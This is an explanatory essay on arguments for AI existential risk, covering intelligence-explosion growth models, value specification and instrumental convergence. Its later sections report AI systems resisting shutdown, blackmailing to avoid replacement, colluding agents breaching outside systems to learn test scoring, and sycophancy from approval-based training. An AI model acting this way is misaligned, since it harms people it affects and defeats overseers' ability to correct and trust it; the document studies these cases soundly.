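The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, restated the argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

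1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Defeaters are things that stop intelligent systems from using their abilities to build better systems, such as a disaster or a decision not to build them. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. The argument is therefore consistent with a soft takeoff, and someone can accept all of it while rejecting Yudkowsky's forecast of days to months.

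The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers assumed they would use an extendible method, one that people can refine to get a more intelligent result. Writing learning programs probably qualifies, but ordinary human reproduction does not. Copying a human brain into a computer might not either, because a more exact copy would be more faithful to the original but no more intelligent. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a method extendible without limit would have to produce systems that efficiently solve ever larger cases of certain puzzles, which most computer scientists think is impossible. Defenders answered that people cannot solve those cases either, and that an intelligence explosion requires only a machine that vastly outperforms people.

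The argument depends most on its third premise, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can build one 10% more capable than itself, fifty rounds of this produce a machine about 117 times as capable as the first. Chalmers knew that returns might diminish. If the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, halving each time, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. His premises show where the argument could fail, but they do not establish which of the two series is realistic.

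Yudkowsky took up that question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He wanted each side to write down the return curve it assumed and work out which historical facts about human evolution, computer hardware or chess programs would refute it. He presented these as open questions, a more modest position than he had taken in 2008.

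### The growth equation

The simplest such curve has one unknown. Let *I* be the level of intelligence, and let the speed of improvement depend on the current level:

d*I*/d*t* = *I*^*p*

The exponent *p* measures the returns. If *p* = 1, doubling the intelligence doubles the speed of improvement. If *p* is lower, the speed less than doubles, and if it is higher, the speed more than doubles. Starting from *I* = 1 at time 0, the solution is

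*I*(*t*) = [1 + (1 − *p*)*t*]^(1/(1 − *p*)) for *p* ≠ 1, and *I*(*t*) = e^*t* for *p* = 1

| Time | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

At time 0.2 the three cases are so close that no existing test of AI could distinguish them. By time 1.9 they differ by a factor of a hundred. The equation must have stopped describing anything real by the time it reaches infinity, and people who use such models generally expect growth to hit some limit before then. Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement about speed is largely about the value of *p*.

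Economists had a related equation already. In 1995 Charles Jones modelled the growth of technology, *A*, as the work of *L* researchers:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ*A*^(1 − β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. The term β allows for good ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers and β above zero, technology grows more slowly than an exponential. But suppose AI does the research, and let *A* be the efficiency of its software. With a fixed amount of computing power *C*, twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers, so *L* = *CA*. The equation becomes

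d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*^λ*A*^(1 + λ − β)

So *p* = 1 + λ − β, and growth is explosive exactly when λ is larger than β. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes this as a contest between diminishing returns, which slow growth, and self-improvement, which speeds it up.

Bottlenecks lower *p*. An AI researcher that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for its experiments, which need computing power as well as clever ideas. Suppose better thinking alone would give *p* = 1.5, but progress depends on thinking to the power 0.6 and on experiments to the power 0.4. If the supply of experiments is fixed, *p* falls to 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and growth is slower than exponential instead of explosive. If thinking cannot replace experiments at all, progress eventually goes no faster than the experiments. The AI might find ways to learn more from each experiment, though,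 so the size of the effect has to be determined empirically.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* accounts for the time each trip round the feedback loop takes. The differential equation treats feedback as instantaneous, but training a new model takes months and building better chip-making machinery can take decades. If every trip takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Capability can still grow faster than an exponential, but it cannot become infinite at a fixed date, even with *p* = 2. On this view, growth would probably quicken as AI takes over more of the research, become a very fast exponential once the loop cannot get any shorter, and finally level off.

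In Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the multiplication factor from the Chicago pile returns in a more exact form:

*R* = χ*a*/σ

The letter *a* stands for how much a gain in AI ability would raise the productivity of later research. Only a fraction χ of that increase carries through testing, review and training to the next system, and σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one generation to the next when *R* is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. Spending more money or computing power can speed up progress without changing *R*. In a given field, *R* can rise above 1 and later fall below it once research has become hard enough.

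Burtsev's model also bears on the 2008 debate. Suppose two laboratories each have an *R* of 0.7 from their own work, too low for either to run away alone. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's advances, the combined figure is 1.1 and both run away together. Hanson thought leaks would keep any one firm from getting far ahead. He may have been right, but the same leaks could start an explosion that no firm could have started alone.

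### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad made the most detailed case against the claim that self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He first argued that anyone who predicts such growth needs strong evidence, because very few things have ever grown like that for long. Hanson's history of the economy is a partial answer, because growth did speed up enormously, more than once, but those transitions took generations and involved whole societies.

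Thorstad then argued that research is becoming less productive. Nicholas Bloom and other economists found that keeping up the historical growth in the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is good evidence against any model in which ideas stay equally easy to find. It is weaker evidence against Jones's equation when the researchers are AIs. Over those four decades, the number of researchers needed doubled a little over four times, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. If researchers had multiplied as fast as transistors, there would have been far more of them than the work required. However, chips also need factories and capital, and software research may have worse returns than chip research did.

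His next two objections are that speeding up most steps of a process helps little if one slow step remains, and that physics limits what any computer can do. The second point is sound, but the limit could be very high. Yudkowsky had calculated in his 2008 chapter that physics allows a brain to run a million times faster than a human one. Lower limits are more relevant, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several, including those of silicon chips and the available training data. On the first objection, two of the economists who have modelled slow steps wrote in their note for METR that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming.

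Thorstad also argued that large improvements in the ingredients of AI produce only modest gains in intelligence. For example, computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while the ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line. But chess ratings are logarithmic, so a straight line in ratings means exponential growth in a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither ratings nor odds are obviously the right measure of intelligence, which is a problem both for Thorstad and for anyone who says that intelligence will grow exponentially.

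The physicist David Deutsch makes a simpler objection, that AI would add nothing new in kind because "we already have billions of humans". *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an early list, quotes him. Its reply is that digital minds can run faster, copy themselves and coordinate their goals, none of which is true of billions of separate people.

Thorstad argues persuasively that the growth assumptions lack adequate support. Good and Chalmers gave reasons why feedback could be strong, but neither measured it. However, Thorstad's objections do not establish that *p* is below 1, and a short intelligence explosion would be enough to cause trouble even if it were much smaller than the one he argued against.

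### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

AI now does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff copying short pieces of code from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, then handing whole files to coding agents. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news article about the company's figures, Claude's share of Anthropic's code rose from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding tool to 80%. In 2026, code output per person reached eight times its earlier level.

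Research has not sped up nearly as much, and Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The two findings are compatible because writing code is only part of research. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and is now eight times faster, the whole job is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8 times faster. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more useful code. People are also poor judges of their own gains. In a METR experiment published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of that spring but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the gap between belief and measurement is a reason to be careful with figures from staff surveys.

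Nine economists tried to turn such figures into an estimate of the feedback itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI could keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training computers. In their basic model better algorithms help in two ways. They affect how easy the next algorithm is to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps it find the next algorithm. Write *s* for the strength of the first effect. Write *a* for the percentage gain in capability from a 1% improvement in algorithms, and *c* for the percentage rise in the rate of algorithmic progress from a 1% gain in capability. Progress sustains its own acceleration when

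*s* + *ca* > 1

The left side is *p* in the growth equation. Historical studies put *s* well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so the second loop has to make up the difference.

To test the condition, they measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. They calculated that for acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived. They found that this figure has been rising, and they would not rule out its reaching 15% in the near future.

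The estimate is the best available, but it is shaky. It relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and two of its authors called the calibration "very loose" in their METR note. They want the companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending and how many technical advances come from AI. The paper also warns that AI might get very good at the measurable parts of its own development without becoming much better at anything else. The loop could then speed up with little effect on the outside world.

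Fast recent progress is not enough to show that AI is improving itself rapidly. According to World Commerce Review, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, which would raise capability quickly even if AI contributed nothing to research. Burtsev points out that progress can be rapid with *R* below 1, and that a field where *R* has just passed 1 may show no visible change for a while. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that progress can speed up over calendar time even while each improvement takes more work, provided that more contributors work in parallel and share their results.

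The evidence so far suggests that a self-sustaining intelligence explosion has not started, but it does not rule one out in the next few years. Even a much weaker effect could leave people too little time to respond. If AI research ran at ten times its human pace without accelerating further, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

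## The claim that its goals would be dangerous by default

A superintelligence could do enormous harm, but it does not follow that it would. In the draft of his chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky used the name "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" for the mistake of inferring that an AI will do something because it can. His example was the argument that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake one the size of a city. He also applied the point to his own side, since a person who concludes that nobody should build AI because it could wipe out humanity has left out the AI's motives.

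The early writers made two claims about a superintelligence's goals. The first was that it would not share human values unless its builders managed to give it those values, which would be difficult. The second was that an AI with almost any other goals would gather resources and resist shutdown, which would bring it into conflict with people. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other, because an AI with bizarre goals would be harmless if it had no use for power, and one that did seek power might still be harmless if it cared about people.

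### The space of possible minds

Yudkowsky gave an evolutionary reason why human minds are so alike. If a complex organ needed ten genes, and each gene occurred independently in half the population, only one individual in 1,024 would have the whole working organ, so natural selection could do little with it. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually. AI designs have no shared ancestry of this kind, and Yudkowsky thought two of them might differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia.

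People who have only dealt with human minds tend to give every other mind human features. One early writer cited an experiment in which psychologists told subjects about a computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. When answering questions about stories involving Uncomp, the subjects still tended to give it human limits.

The variety of possible minds is a good reason not to assume that an intelligent mind will be kind, but it is poor evidence that any particular AI will be dangerous, because engineers do not pick designs at random. Most possible arrangements of metal cannot fly, but engineers build airliners that fly safely. Yudkowsky himself warned against predictions about AIs in general, and described the task as choosing one system that its builders can justifiably expect to have good effects. The danger then depends on how accurately builders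 can specify what they want.

### Paperclips and the complexity of value

The best-known example in this literature appears twice in Bostrom's 2003 paper. He first imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, to show that an artificial mind need not have human motives. Later he described how a well-meaning team might build one by accident, by making a big mistake in designing its goal system. The machine would then turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. The paperclips are an illustration of how a machine could be extremely competent without that competence improving its goal.

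He also described a subtler failure, in which the machine creates a world that looks good to people now but has permanently lost something they need to flourish. The movement called the underlying difficulty the complexity of value, meaning that no short formula captures everything people want for its own sake. Yudkowsky and colleagues added that people cannot see this complexity by introspection, so a simple goal can look complete to the person who proposes it.

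In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a device that forces whatever outcome its user specifies. A man whose mother is inside a burning building sets the device to get her as far from the building's centre as possible. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. He could add the condition that she must be alive, but she might then survive with terrible injuries, and each further condition leaves other gaps. He wouldn't need to list conditions for a firefighter, who already shares nearly all of his values. *Value is Fragile* (2009) extended the point to the whole future. A mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

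Engineers usually make machines safe by working out in advance what can happen inside them. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky explained why this would not work for general AI. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could not list the right move for every position, and a machine limited to moves they had chosen would have played no better than they did. They instead specified the result, winning the game, and let the machine find the moves. Builders of a general AI would likewise have to tell it to choose actions whose consequences do not harm people, and a mistake in their description of harm could affect anything it did.

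These examples assume that nobody can correct the machine afterwards. Laws and contracts also leave out much of what people want, and people get by because they can amend them. An incomplete goal is a catastrophe only if the AI becomes too powerful to correct before anyone notices what is missing. A slow takeoff would greatly weaken this part of the argument.

### Training an AI on smiles

Yudkowsky divided failed attempts at Friendly AI into two overlapping kinds. In a technical failure, the code does not do what its builders think it does. In a philosophical failure, the builders choose the wrong aim, so the AI helps nobody even if it works as planned. His example of a philosophical failure was a programmer who believes that communism, or some other political system, will make people happy and writes it into an AI as a goal. Because the AI's goal is the political system and not people's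 happiness, it would have no reason to stop even if it learned from evidence that the system made everyone miserable.

Yudkowsky's example of a technical failure came from Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In a 2001 article, Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more intelligent ones as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. Yudkowsky sent his criticism to several mailing lists on 4 June 2006, in a message titled *Two draft papers*. He asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as one. If it did, a superintelligence that used the network as its values might cover the galaxy in molecular smiley faces.

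He compared this with a possibly untrue story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. It then classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance. All the researchers' tank photographs came from cloudy days and all the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

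In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the smiley scenario contradictory because it required an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. He thought the scenario showed Yudkowsky's "preference for drama over reason". He also objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one primitive kind of neural network. Reinforcement learning is a general framework for learning from rewards, and many algorithms fit it.

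In their exchange of 15 June 2006, Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from sorting them the way someone wants. Any computer can distinguish a picture of a smiley from one of a face. But neither picture is labeled as a good example, so the AI has to infer a rule from its training pictures, and many rules fit them.

Pictures of four pixels, each black or white, show the problem on a small scale. There are 16 such pictures, and 2^16 = 65,536 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If a trainer labels ten of the pictures, nearly all of the sortings are ruled out, but 2^6 = 64 still fit all ten labels, and any given unlabelled picture is a smile in half of them. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky put the number of possible sortings for pictures 256 pixels square at 2^(2^65,536). Which one a system learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer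 some rules to others, and that bias may not match what the trainer had in mind.

Hibbard accepted that "classify" was the better word. But he pointed out that people constantly rely on agreeing with each other about classifications, and argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI would learn to agree with them too if agreement earned it reward. By 2006 he had also changed his proposal, rejecting hard-wired recognition in favor of an AI that keeps learning what people count as happiness. Yudkowsky thought the new version had the same flaw, because an AI rewarded when people agree with it might manufacture tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" He still used the 2001 version in his chapter because he thought it was clearer, and mentioned the newer one in a footnote.

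*Magical Categories* continued the argument in 2008. If Hibbard did teach an AI exactly what he meant by a smile, the AI would seem to work while it was weak, because it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it was powerful enough, it could fix people's faces into permanent smiles and copy them. This would be a philosophical failure, because the AI would have learned the right concept but that concept was the wrong goal. One commenter thought the early period would be worse than Yudkowsky suggested, because an AI that wanted as many smiles as possible would care little about the few its programmers gave it, and would behave well mainly to deceive them until it could get more.

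Yudkowsky was right that intelligence alone does not determine which classification an AI will adopt. A much larger network trained on the same hundred photographs could still have learned to classify them by weather. But as Hibbard pointed out, the example relied on very limited training data and on values that could never change. The argument shows that training can fail in this way, but not how often it does.

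### Friendly AI and coherent extrapolated volition

The institute proposed building an AI that had the right goals from the start. A common objection was that a clever enough AI would rewrite its own code and remove whatever its builders had put there. Yudkowsky and colleagues answered with a thought experiment in which Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse it because he does not want people to die. They argued that an AI that could predict the effects of changing its goals would have the same kind of reason to keep them.

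Bostrom had made a similar argument in 2003, but he limited it to minds with a single, clearly identified top goal and thought humans might not have one. If the argument is right, it also applies to bad goals, so a paperclip maker would refuse a pill that made it care about people.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to work out what the AI's goal should be. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out the volition of humanity as a whole, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". The AI would act where those wishes agreed.

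He described three things that should make the AI more cautious. "Spread" is how unpredictable someone's volition is, "muddle" is how much it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. A strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If human wishes were too chaotic, the AI was supposed to call a programmer or shut itself down.

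Nobody turned this into a working design. Yudkowsky called the calculation that would derive Fred's volition from a description of his brain "something complicated", and the three measures had no formulas. He thought the hardest problem was designing a framework for the goal that would not automatically wipe out humanity, rather than choosing something good for the AI to do, and he warned that "arguing about Friendliness is easy, fun, and distracting". He considered it relatively straightforward in theory to keep a well-specified goal stable while the AI rewrote itself. The document went out of date within two days, according to a note near its start.

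LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the idea: it is extremely difficult to implement, and human values might not converge. The second is serious because the result could depend heavily on whose wishes the AI includes and how far it extrapolates them. According to the wiki, Yudkowsky soon decided he had confused the question of how an AI should begin working out what to do with the question of what kind of world would be nice to live in.

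Nine years later, the research programme was still at an early stage. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said his next task was to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps posting the first draft on Facebook.

### Why different goals lead to the same means

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI with the wrong goals would usually be dangerous, even if those goals sounded completely safe. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he claimed that a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special precautions.

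Suppose the robot's goal is to win as many games as possible, and it expects to win 1,000 more if it stays on and none if it is turned off. An action that lowers its chance of being turned off by one percentage point is therefore worth ten expected wins. Even without any fear of death, the robot should take that action if it means giving up fewer than ten. Omohundro (2016) wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew could easily follow this reasoning, while some people in his lecture audiences stood up and shouted at him.

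Similar reasoning applies to other means. More computing power would help the robot find better moves, and more money would buy more computing power. The robot would also do better if it improved its own design and stopped others from changing its goal. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and defined them in the paper's abstract as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". So he was describing a default, which good design might change.

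Yudkowsky and colleagues used the drive for resources to explain why an AI that was indifferent to people might kill them. People need energy, land and food, which the AI could use for its own goal. Suppose it has 100 units of energy, each unit makes one paperclip, and only paperclips count towards its goal. Leaving even one unit for people would mean making one fewer paperclip, so the plan that best serves its goal leaves them nothing.

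In 2012 Bostrom stated the two ideas in the form that most later writers use. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same means, including survival, stable goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

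The young Yudkowsky's case for haste depended on the orthogonality thesis being false. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means, which was his answer to the many people who find it absurd that something brilliant could care only about paperclips. An AI could be extremely good at these things and know everything philosophers know about ethics without that knowledge affecting its goal. The thesis is plausible in that sense, but it is a claim about which minds are possible and doesn't establish how likely engineers are to build a dangerous one.

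Instrumental convergence has exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) raised a more practical objection, that a program's goals may have no meaning outside the space it searches. A real chess program searches only board positions, so it has no way to consider protecting its power supply. This objection works well against Omohundro's chess example but is weaker for modern AI agents, which can read files, run commands and use networks, and may come across the means of their own shutdown while doing a task.

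Other reasons can also outweigh a reason to seek power. A billion dollars would help a person with almost any ambition, but few people rob banks, partly because they might get caught and partly because they think it is wrong. An AI about as capable as its human opponents might do better by cooperating with them. The prediction of disaster depends on the AI having little to fear from people and not caring about them.

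### A theorem about power

Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed instrumental convergence mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They modelled an agent that moves between states of a world and receives a reward for each state it visits. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy collects the most reward over time.

Suppose the agent must choose between two branches. The left branch leads to one end state, A. The right branch leads to a junction from which the agent can reach any of three end states, B, C or D. The agent stays in its end state forever and is patient enough that only the reward there matters. If the four rewards come independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest one, so the right branch is best three times in four.

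Counting gives the same result. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to A in 6 of them and to B, C or D in the other 18. So whatever the four rewards are, most assignments put the highest one in the branch with more options. Turner and colleagues proved a general version. If the options after one action include a copy of all the options after another, the first action is optimal for at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function, and often for many more.

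If being turned off leads to one end state and staying on leaves 999 others within reach, staying on is best 99.9% of the time. No one has to give the agent a desire to survive, because being turned off rules out nearly everything else.

Critics object that the theorem concerns optimal policies under random rewards, and companies do not choose rewards at random. A developer who wants an AI to accept shutdown can train it on rewards that favour shutdown, and the developer's choice then matters more than the count of end states. The count also depends on how the model divides the world into states. If A were split into five states that differed in some detail, the left branch would have five options against three and would be best five times in eight.

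Real systems are not optimal either. Training adjusts a neural network until it does well enough on its training tasks, and the network may end up with habits and aims that differ from the reward. Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes a network during training but is not necessarily what the trained network pursues. That year he and Prasad Tadepalli extended the theorem to systems that need not be optimal, as long as changing their settings can direct them toward different outcomes. Their result still depends on an assumption about which settings training will produce, which is the question people most want answered.

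### What language models changed

The early writers imagined programmers writing down a goal, or training a system to learn it from a small set of examples. Language models learn from text that includes moral arguments, court cases and complaints about unwanted results. A current model can easily explain why someone who asks for more smiles does not want molecular smileys. It can also discuss new moral problems that its training data never settled, which *Magical Categories* presented as a kind of problem that induction from labelled examples could not handle.

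Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4's abilities were evidence against what MIRI's writers had said about the difficulty of specifying human values. If GPT-4 could judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, people already had something close to a usable description of those values. Yudkowsky and his allies replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand what people want, and that the difficulty was making it care.

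The older texts partly support both sides. In 2006 Yudkowsky said that a powerful AI could easily tell smileys from faces. But in *Magical Categories* he called the real problem of Friendly AI "one of communication". He said the AI had to learn the boundaries of ideas such as "good", and that no training data could fully convey those boundaries. Language models have learned far more about them from data than his claim suggests.

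Commenters on *Varieties of Doom* had the same dispute about Bostrom, and one of them distinguished what an AI understands early in training from what it understands as a superintelligence. The timing matters because an AI that understands human values only after becoming powerful may already have other goals and a reason to protect them. If it understands human values early, its trainers can use that understanding to shape its goals. Language models understand a great deal about human values while humans still control them, which makes the problem look easier than it did in 2008.

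Defenders of the claim often reply by comparing training with evolution, which favoured people who had more surviving children. People now understand this and use contraception anyway. The comparison is imperfect because developers, unlike evolution, can test a model, question it and retrain it for particular behaviour. But developers still reward what a model does, so the problem in the smiles example remains. A model that cares about people and one that only tries to please its graders may give the same answers in every test.

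A mild version of that problem has already occurred. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI said one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model could presumably have explained why flattery is bad advice, but its training had rewarded approval, much as Yudkowsky warned Hibbard it might. OpenAI noticed within days and withdrew the update, so the case also supports the view that developers can fix such mistakes as they go.

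Yudkowsky's later writing puts more emphasis on whether people will have time to solve alignment. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that they could solve it with a hundred years and unlimited attempts. He expected them to fail because they would have to succeed on "the first critical try", with an AI powerful enough that a serious mistake would leave them no chance to try again.

### Evidence from AI agents

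Since 2025, researchers have been able to test some of these predictions on AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put 16 leading models in charge of email at imaginary companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had closed off most other ways for the model to avoid replacement, and they knew of no such case in real use. The experiment shows that, under pressure, these models could act as Omohundro predicted, but the 96% figure does not estimate how often they would do so in ordinary work.

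In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter and colleagues gave models simple tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when told not to interfere with it. Researchers at Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the test and found that the models they studied stopped resisting once the instructions clearly put shutdown ahead of the task. Both results suggest that the models were trying to finish their tasks and had no general goal of survival. Omohundro's chess robot has no such goal either, but the DeepMind result shows that a clear instruction can sometimes counteract the drive to resist shutdown.

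In the most serious incident so far outside a staged scenario, OpenAI agents in a July 2026 test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

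METR's reading fits instrumental convergence better than a robot rebellion. An agent trying to do well on a test can use information about the scoring, and access to someone else's computers is a way to get it. The scale of the cooperation also counts against the idea that separate agents would necessarily keep each other in check. But the agents were taking a hacking test, so breaking into computers was close to what OpenAI had asked them to do, and their mistake was attacking a target outside the test. The known facts can be explained without a hidden long-term goal or any attempt to gain lasting power.

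In a similar case, Anthropic found that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). If the models mistook the real organizations for part of the exercise, the case is weak evidence about their goals.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute are harder to explain that way, because the attacks went beyond the testers' targets. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had turned off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, so the figures do not describe the public version, and two models are too few to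 establish a trend. Still, the results count against the hope that more capable models will automatically respect limits better.

OpenAI later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Yudkowsky's critics can fairly count it in their favour that the company found the problem and acted on it before release. But OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to build a model that stayed within its limits, and had not yet managed to do so.

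## The case for putting AI ahead of other global risks

Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and asteroid impacts could also kill enormous numbers of people, but someone with limited money and time has to choose among these risks, and the early writers chose AI. In a 2007 statement, Carl Shulman, who later wrote papers with the Singularity Institute, said that after years of studying existential risks he had concluded that the risk from an AI with badly specified goals "dominates".

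The text comes from blakestacey, who quoted it at length on the forum awful.systems to mock it. *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* covers his public writing from December 2006 on but does not list the text, so the attribution depends on an unfriendly source.

Shulman expected people to keep trying to build AI, and to have a better chance of succeeding as computing power and neuroscience advanced. He thought the result might destroy everything of value that humanity could ever reach unless the programmers solved extremely hard problems in philosophy and computer science. He judged the stakes many orders of magnitude greater than those of vaccine research, and an AI disaster much more likely than an asteroid impact. He planned to raise his income and spend most of it on the problem.

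He asked less of his readers, arguing that even those who thought AI very unlikely in the coming decades should put significant effort into learning about it. This is easier to defend than asking for donations, because a few weeks of reading is a small commitment and could change where someone donates for the rest of their life. A reader called gaverick was inclined to agree, but wanted something rigorous to show people who had found Yudkowsky's essays too informal. Shulman suggested Bostrom and Kurzweil.

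### Astronomical waste

The huge stakes in Shulman's statement rest on a calculation by Bostrom. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity forgoes by not yet having settled other stars. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to contain about 10^13 stars. Advanced technology might draw 10^42 computing operations a second from each, and simulating a human brain might take 10^17. That gives

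10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 simulated people alive at once

If each simulated person lives for a century, every century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives, which Bostrom rounded to 10^29 a second. He also estimated the loss with only biological humans, ten billion around each star, and it was still more than ten trillion lives a second.

These numbers look like a reason to hurry, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now could speed up settlement by years or decades at most. Let *T* be the number of years for which a civilization could use the stars, and suppose that each year is equally valuable. Raising the chance of getting there by Δ*p* is then worth Δ*p* × *T* years. If *T* is a billion years, one percentage point is worth

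0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 years

*T* could well be longer, so Bostrom wrote that a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk would justify a delay of over 10 million years. He reduced utilitarian ethics, which seeks the greatest total well-being, to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, people now usually use his title to mean the cost of never settling the stars, whereas Bostrom meant the cost of settling them late.

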